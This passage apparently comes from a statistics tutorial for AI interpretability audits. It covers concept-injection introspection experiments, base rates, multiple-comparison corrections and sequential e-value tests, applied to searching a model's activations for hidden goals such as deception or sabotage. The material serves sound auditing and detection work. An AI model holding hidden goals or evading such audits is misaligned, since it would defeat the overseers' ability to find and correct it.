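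But two biases together could produce a hit. The disturbance might make the model say yes, and the vector, still active during the reply, might then make it write the concept word. Requiring the yes to come first does not rule this out. Macar and colleagues wrote the start of Gemma's reply, a claim to have detected a thought, and let the model finish the sentence. In one test on 100 concepts, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time. So once a model has said yes, the correct name is only modest additional evidence.

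Lederman and Mahowald separated detecting an injection from naming the concept by stopping the injection before Qwen began its reply. Detection changed little, but for injections at layer 50 and above, the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Many of the names in the original experiment evidently came from the injection continuing during the reply.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by injecting the concept into an earlier part of the conversation, then asking about it and sampling text only when the injection is off. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reported only 0.3% of injections at first. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in language models, this rose to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

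Another control is to ask the model for a word without mentioning injected thoughts. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) used this control with six models that can also process images. On each trial, the model saw a plain gray image and had to report what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was. In the control, it received the same injection but had to name the main object and the first word that came to mind.

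| Model | Yes, concept vector | Yes, random vector | Detects and names the concept | Names it as the first word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 0.0% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 21.3% | 5.3% | Did not follow the prompt |

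Only Gemma-3-27B named the concept more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for any word. It raised 3 false alarms in 972 trials without an injection, so its detection d′ of 2.6 needs no correction. The comparison between the two prompts is imperfect because asking about thoughts may bring out the injected word more easily than asking for the first word that comes to mind.

Qwen3-VL-8B had a stronger detection result, reporting an injection in 61% of concept-injection trials and in none of the 151 controls (d′ = 3.0). But d′ falls to 1.6 when random vectors are the control, and the model almost never named the injected concept. Most of LLaVA-1.5-7B's reports could be responses to any kind of disturbance.

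### Choosing the best layer and strength

Lindsey's 20% detection rate comes from the layer and strength that worked best, and choosing the best of many results inflates the rate. Suppose an investigator tries 20 settings with 50 trials each, and the true hit rate is 10% at every setting. The highest observed hit rate will average 18.5%, and it will be 20% or more in 39% of such experiments.

Choosing the best setting inflates the hit rate less if that setting is truly much better than the rest, as seems true of Opus 4.1, where success peaked at a particular layer. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect. If the hit rate were 3% at each of 20 settings, the chance that any of them would reach ten hits in 50 trials would be about 1 in 25,000. The control result doesn't have to be adjusted for selection, because trials without an injection involve no choice of layer or strength.

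To remove the inflation, an investigator runs new trials at the best setting and reports only those results. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried 35 combinations of layer and strength on 50 concepts, and the one they chose gave 38% for Gemma. The same setting gave 33% on 100 new concepts. The drop is small enough to be chance, but 33% is the fairer estimate because the new concepts weren't used to choose the setting.

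Lindsey ran another 50 trials that are close to a fresh sample. The prompt invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected word without claiming to detect it. Opus 4.1 still reported injections 18% of the time. If Lindsey did not choose a new layer and strength for this prompt, selecting them for the original trials probably did not inflate the 20% by much.

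The new trials should use new concepts as well as new random samples, because some concepts are much easier to detect than others. At one setting, Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time and never detected "monuments". When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues sampled five replies for each of 150 concepts, the detection rate was 32.1%, with a 95% interval from 26.0% to 39.2%. That interval is about twice as wide as 750 independent replies would give, and about as wide as 190 would give.

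The prompt also has to stay the same. With a reworded prompt, the Gemma model that had raised 3 false alarms in 972 trials reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects, although nobody had injected anything. It named things it associated with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple.

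## Searching many readings for something rare: base rates, multiple comparisons and when to stop

In the injection experiments, researchers decided how many trials would contain a concept. An auditor searching transcripts for a hidden goal cannot choose how many will show one, and usually expects very few. Even a tool with a low false positive rate can then produce mostly false alarms.

### What a single hit is worth

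Suppose an auditor takes one reading from each of 1,000 activations, and the model represents a hidden goal in 1% of them. The tool mentions a hidden goal in 30% of readings when there is one and in 1% when there is none. (The case is invented.) On average, the auditor gets these results:

| | Activations | Hits | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| No hidden goal | 990 | 9.9 | 980.1 |
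| Total | 1,000 | 12.9 | 987.1 |

Only 3 of the 12.9 hits are real, so a hit is right about 23% of the time. This share is the predictive value of a hit. Bayes' rule gives it for any base rate b, hit rate h and false-positive rate f:

predictive value = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f) = 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.0099) = 0.23

The same rule is easier to use with odds. Before the reading, the odds of a hidden goal are 1 to 99. A hit is 30 times as likely with a hidden goal as without one (h/f), so it raises the odds to 30 to 99. A miss lowers the probability only slightly, from 1% to 0.7%.

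| Base rate | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 77% | 53% |
| 1% | 75% | 23% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 23% | 3% | 1% |

An auditor who finds no false positives in 100 control readings knows only that the false-positive rate is probably below 3%, so at a base rate of 1% the predictive value could be as low as 9%. Lowering the false-positive rate helps more than raising the hit rate. Raising the hit rate from 30% to 90% would increase the predictive value from 23% to 48%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would increase it to 75%.

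The total number of hits doesn't show whether any of the activations contain a hidden goal. The auditor expects 12.9 hits if 1% of them do and 10 if none do, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To detect that difference four times out of five, the auditor would need about 17,000 readings of suspect activations and as many of controls.

### What a second reading adds

The auditor can read the 13 or so flagged activations again. If the tool's errors are independent, 30% of the real hits and 1% of the false ones will be flagged again. That leaves 0.9 real cases and 0.1 false ones on average, so an activation flagged twice has a hidden goal 90% of the time.

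But errors can cluster, so a tool that misreads an activation once may well misread it again. The table shows the effect of making false hits more likely to repeat while real cases still produce a hit in 30% of readings.

| Chance that a false hit repeats | Real cases with two hits | False cases with two hits | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 48% |
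| 30% | 0.9 | 3.0 | 23% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 8.9 | 9% |

At 30%, the second hit adds nothing, because it is equally likely in real and false cases. At 90%, it is evidence against a hidden goal, since the tool repeats its errors more reliably than its correct answers. An auditor who treated the readings as independent would still report 90% confidence.

The auditor can measure the repeat rate by rereading false hits from a control. If it is close to 1%, taking ten more readings of each flagged activation is worthwhile. Requiring at least two hits in those ten would keep 85% of the real cases and 0.4% of the false ones, and would take about 130 extra readings. If the repeat rate is high, the auditor needs evidence with different sources of error, such as new responses to the same prompt or an experiment on the model's behaviour. Neither approach recovers the seven hidden goals that the first reading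 missed.

### The dead salmon

So far the auditor has looked for one thing. Looking for many things at once makes a false positive more likely, as neuroscientists showed in 2009 with a dead salmon. *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* describes how Bennett, Baird and colleagues put the salmon in a brain scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling.

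A typical brain scan divides the image into about 130,000 small cubes called voxels, and the software tests each one for a response to the photographs. With a threshold of p < 0.001, that many tests would give about 130 false positives on average. The researchers used this threshold and also required at least three active voxels together, but they still found a cluster of activity in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. Both disappeared when they corrected for the number of tests, even with an error rate of 25% instead of 5%.

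The mistake was common in 2008, when 26% of the relevant articles in *NeuroImage* reported no such correction. Many researchers relied instead on a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size, but the salmon study showed that even a strict threshold can produce false positives if there are enough tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to research on the internals of AI models. In place of a dead fish, it uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so the network has learned nothing. The researchers fed it 300 film reviews and tested many features of its activations for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, some of the correlations were significant at the 0.05 level.

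A correction for the number of tests would remove those correlations, but it would not help with the paper's second experiment. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognize positive reviews from the activations of the real BERT, using 1,000 sentences, and did the same for 100 copies with random weights. The p-value for each layer was

(1 + number of random networks that did at least as well) / (100 + 1).

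Every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. At a threshold of 0.05, that means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the real one. This is probably because words such as "awful" are already in the input, and random layers preserve enough information about them for a classifier to use.

A related test on place names did find something the model had learned. A classifier could explain about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates from the input vectors of Pythia-160M, a small language model. After random layers processed those vectors, this fell to about 38%. The classifier did clearly better with the output of the real model's last layers than with that of the random ones.

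Guessing is therefore too weak a baseline for a claim about what a model has computed. An auditor cannot easily run an NLA on a random network, because the activations would be unlike anything the NLA was trained on, but the text-only control serves a similar purpose.

### Testing twenty themes

Suppose the auditor returns to the reply about the tests and compares its readings with a control for 20 themes, including deception, flattery, sabotage and fear of being replaced. If none of the themes differs between the conditions and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

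1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

This assumes the tests are independent. Fisher's test on small counts raises fewer false alarms than its threshold allows, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The chance of any false alarm is at most the sum of the 20 separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% even if the themes are related. However, the correction reduces power. The table uses assumed true hit rates of 30% and 0% for one of the themes.

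| Readings per condition | Hits needed, one theme | Power, one theme | Hits needed, 20 themes | Power, 20 themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 35% | 7 | 1% |
| 30 | 5 | 97% | 8 | 72% |
| 50 | 5 | Over 99% | 9 | 98% |

With ten readings per condition, searching 20 themes is almost hopeless. With 50, the correction costs very little.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among everything the auditor reports. In the audit of 1,000 activations, that share was 77%. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with a limit of k × 0.05/20. They find the last p-value within its limit, then accept that theme and all those ranked before it.

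Here is an invented result with 50 readings per condition and no hits in the control for any of these five themes. The other 15 p-values are all above 0.05.

| Rank | Hits in the suspect readings | One-sided p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/50 | 0.0006 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 8/50 | 0.0029 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 7/50 | 0.0062 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 6/50 | 0.013 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 5/50 | 0.028 | 0.0125 |

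Without a correction, the auditor would report five themes. Benjamini-Hochberg accepts three, and Bonferroni only the first. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for listing leads to investigate, since a few false ones are acceptable there, while Bonferroni is better if a single false accusation would do serious harm.

The standard Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee covers tests that are independent or tend to err in the same direction. In a short description, though, more of one theme may leave less room for another. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers any relationship between the tests. For 20 themes it divides the limits by 3.6, which would leave only the first theme here.

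### Choosing the word after reading the outputs

Both corrections require the auditor to know how many tests there were, which is hard if the auditor reads the outputs before deciding what to count. Suppose they read ten descriptions of the suspect activation, notice that four mention "concealment", and then find the word in none of ten control descriptions. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.043, as it would for a word chosen in advance, but this auditor would have counted any other word that stood out.

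Some words will appear in several suspect descriptions and no control descriptions by chance. Suppose the tool draws on 500 words, each of which appears in 10% of descriptions in both conditions. Each word has a 1.3% chance of appearing in at least four suspect descriptions and a 35% chance of appearing in no control description, so the chance of both is 0.45%. On average, about two of the 500 words will show this pattern. If the words are independent, 89% of such audits will contain at least one. An auditor who notices such a word and tests only that one has still searched all 500 by reading the descriptions.

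The hit rule leaves similar freedom, because the auditor could decide after seeing the results that "hiding" counts as deception and "may be inaccurate" does not. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated the effect of such choices in psychology experiments. A researcher who could report either of two related measurements, or their average, got a false positive 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. Combining this with three other common kinds of flexibility raised the rate to 61%. With real data, they used such choices to find that students who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger than students who had listened to another song (p = 0.040).

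Choosing the word this way also exaggerates its hit rate, for the same reason that choosing the best layer does. Bennett and colleagues treat this exaggeration as a separate error from multiple comparisons because it affects the size of a finding even when the finding is real. They mention that both errors can be addressed by using one part of the data to choose what to test and an independent part to test it.

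For an auditor, this means treating the first set of readings as a source of ideas. They write down the word, the rule for counting it and the number of new readings before taking fresh readings in both conditions, and use only the fresh readings in the test. In the example above, a word that stood out by luck would repeat its split of at least four to none only 0.45% of the time. A real difference between 30% and 0% would nearly always show up again in 30 fresh readings per condition, so the check adds little work.

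For a claim about misreported test results in general, the fresh readings also have to come from new responses.

### Other languages as a control vocabulary

Another way to avoid choosing a convenient word is to search for its alternatives as well. In Anthropic's investigation of unexpected language switching, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. A program searched each transcript's NLA readings for names of languages. The language of the eventual reply appeared consistently, well before the model began writing in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

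The other languages serve as a control vocabulary. If the NLA just tended to mention foreign languages, it should have mentioned Korean about as often as Russian in the Russian transcript. This control needs no extra readings, and because the target and control words come from the same descriptions, the activation, layer and temperature are the same for both. The model's reply determines which word is the target, so the researchers could not pick whichever language stood out in the readings.

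If the NLA had favoured one of these five languages at random in each transcript, its favourite would have matched the language of the reply in all five transcripts about once in 3,125 attempts (5⁵). This estimate is rough because the NLA could have mentioned other languages too, and some languages are more common than others.

A control vocabulary doesn't rule out text inversion. The Russian transcript mentioned vodka, which could have prompted the NLA to write "Russian". But the readings referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

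The five transcripts can't show how well a mention of Russian predicts a switch, because the researchers chose them because they contained a switch. To measure this, an auditor would need readings from ordinary English conversations and an estimate of how rare switching is. If switching happens in one conversation in 10,000, even a tool that falsely mentions a language in 0.1% of conversations would produce at least ten false alarms for every real case.

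Word counts can also be noisy for reasons other than the investigator's choices. In a different experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted terms for a model's hidden motive as they trained an NLA. The count rose sharply about halfway through training and then fell. They could not explain this and suggested it might be noise in the word matching.

### Querying until the result looks significant

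If an auditor gets three hits against none, then keeps taking a few more readings and checking the p-value until it falls below 0.05, each check adds another chance of a false alarm when the two rates are equal. The auditor stops at the first false alarm, even if more readings would have raised the p-value again.

Statisticians have known the size of this effect for decades. The table combines figures from *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, and *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter that cites 1969 calculations by Armitage and colleagues.

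| Number of checks | Chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 when there is no difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | Nearly 20% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

If a researcher can keep testing without limit, a false alarm becomes certain. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who starts with ten observations per condition and runs a test after each additional pair, up to 50 per condition. The researcher found a false difference 22% of the time. Even one extra test, run after adding ten observations per condition to an initial 20, raised the rate to 7.7%.

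These figures are for tests on averages. They would differ for Fisher's test, which is conservative with small counts. But in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2021) found in simulations that Fisher's test also loses its guarantee on the false positive rate if the researcher stops collecting data when the results look favorable.

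An auditor who plans the checks in advance can use a stricter threshold at each one. The Pocock correction sets it at 0.029 for two checks and 0.022 for three. McPherson found that a threshold of 0.0107 at each of ten checks keeps the total false alarm rate at 5%. The trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine used a plan of this kind with five checks.

### A running likelihood ratio

If the auditor wants to check after every reading and stop at any time, they need a different measure of evidence. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the readings are under two hypotheses. Suppose the auditor tests a hit rate of 30% against a control rate of at most 3%, and begins with a ratio of 1. Each reading then multiplies it:

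hit: 0.30/0.03 = 10

miss: 0.70/0.97 = 0.72

Three hits and seven misses are about 100 times as probable at a hit rate of 30% as at 3% (10³ × 0.72⁷ ≈ 100). The order of the hits does not affect the final ratio.

*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) uses a bet to explain why the auditor may stop at any time. The auditor starts with one dollar, and each reading multiplies their money by 10 or 0.72. If the true rate is 3%, the average multiplier is 0.03 × 10 + 0.97 × 0.72, or about 1. The bet is therefore fair, and no rule for when to quit can make it profitable on average. The chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most 5%, because if it were higher, the auditor could quit at 20 dollars and average more than one dollar. At true rates below 3% the auditor loses money on average, so 3% is the least favourable case.

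By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A threshold of 20 therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, however often the auditor checks. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) notes that the guarantee holds even when a researcher stops on a boss's orders.

The ratio reaches 20 with two hits in the first six readings or three in the first fourteen. If the true hit rate is 30%, it reaches 20 within six readings 58% of the time and within fourteen 86% of the time. Ten misses in a row would bring the ratio down to 0.04, which is good evidence against a hit rate of 30%, but the tool could still detect the goal in 5% of readings.

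### When a threshold of 20 is justified

The factor of 100 depends on the control rate being at most 3%. The auditor's original control, with no hits in ten, is consistent with rates up to 26%. At 26%, a hit multiplies the evidence by only 0.30/0.26, or 1.15, and a miss by 0.70/0.74, or 0.95. Three hits and seven misses then give a combined factor of 1.04, which is almost no evidence.

To justify the 3%, the auditor needs about 100 control readings with no hits, taken before the test with the same tool, question and hit rule. Even then, 3% is a 95% upper bound. If the true rate is higher, the guarantee fails, so the total chance of a false alarm could be as high as 10%. An auditor who wants to keep the total at 5% can allow 2.5% for the bound being too low and 2.5% for a false alarm in the test itself. The bound then rises to 3.6% and the threshold to 40. Three hits in ten still pass, with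 a ratio of about 61.

The readings must also be close to independent. If the tool repeats a false hit whenever it reads the same activation, just two readings raise the ratio to 100. The threshold of 20 is too low for a search through many themes. For 20 themes, the Bonferroni correction raises it to 400.

When the auditor doesn't know the control rate, they can take suspect and control readings in pairs and use the test by Turner and colleagues. In its simplest form, the auditor picks a likely rate for each condition, such as 30% and 3%, and takes the average, 16.5%. Each reading multiplies the evidence by its probability at the rate for its own condition, divided by its probability at the average rate:

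| Reading | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Suspect, hit | 0.30/0.165 = 1.82 |
| Suspect, miss | 0.70/0.835 = 0.84 |
| Control, hit | 0.03/0.165 = 0.18 |
| Control, miss | 0.97/0.835 = 1.16 |

If both conditions share the same true rate, whatever it is, the average multipliers for a suspect and a control reading add up to 2. Their product is then at most 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. A poor guess at the two rates slows the test but doesn't invalidate it. Three hits in ten suspect readings and none in ten control readings give evidence of 7.8, which is short of 20. Another ten pairs with the same hit rates would raise it to 61.

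*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applies a sequential test to a different audit, which checks whether a service secretly sends some of its users' queries to another model. When the service diverted 30% of queries, the test stopped after about 28 queries on average if the substitute was a model of another size from the same family, and after about 68 if it was a different model. It detected both more than 99% of the time. When the substitute differed only in its temperature, the test almost never reached a verdict within the limit of 200 queries. In that case, the auditor should report an inconclusive result.

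An auditor who commits to a maximum number of readings can use a threshold somewhat below 20, according to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), but may lose the guarantee by going past that maximum. Bayesian ratios that average over a prior aren't automatically immune to stopping rules. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) calls the belief that they are folklore, true only under specific conditions.

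A likelihood ratio of 20 limits false alarms, but the probability of a hidden goal also depends on how rare hidden goals are. If 1% of activations contain one, a ratio of 20 raises the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a probability of about 17%, not 95%. The ratio of 100 from three hits in ten raises the probability to about 50%. To reach 90%, the auditor would need a ratio of about 890.
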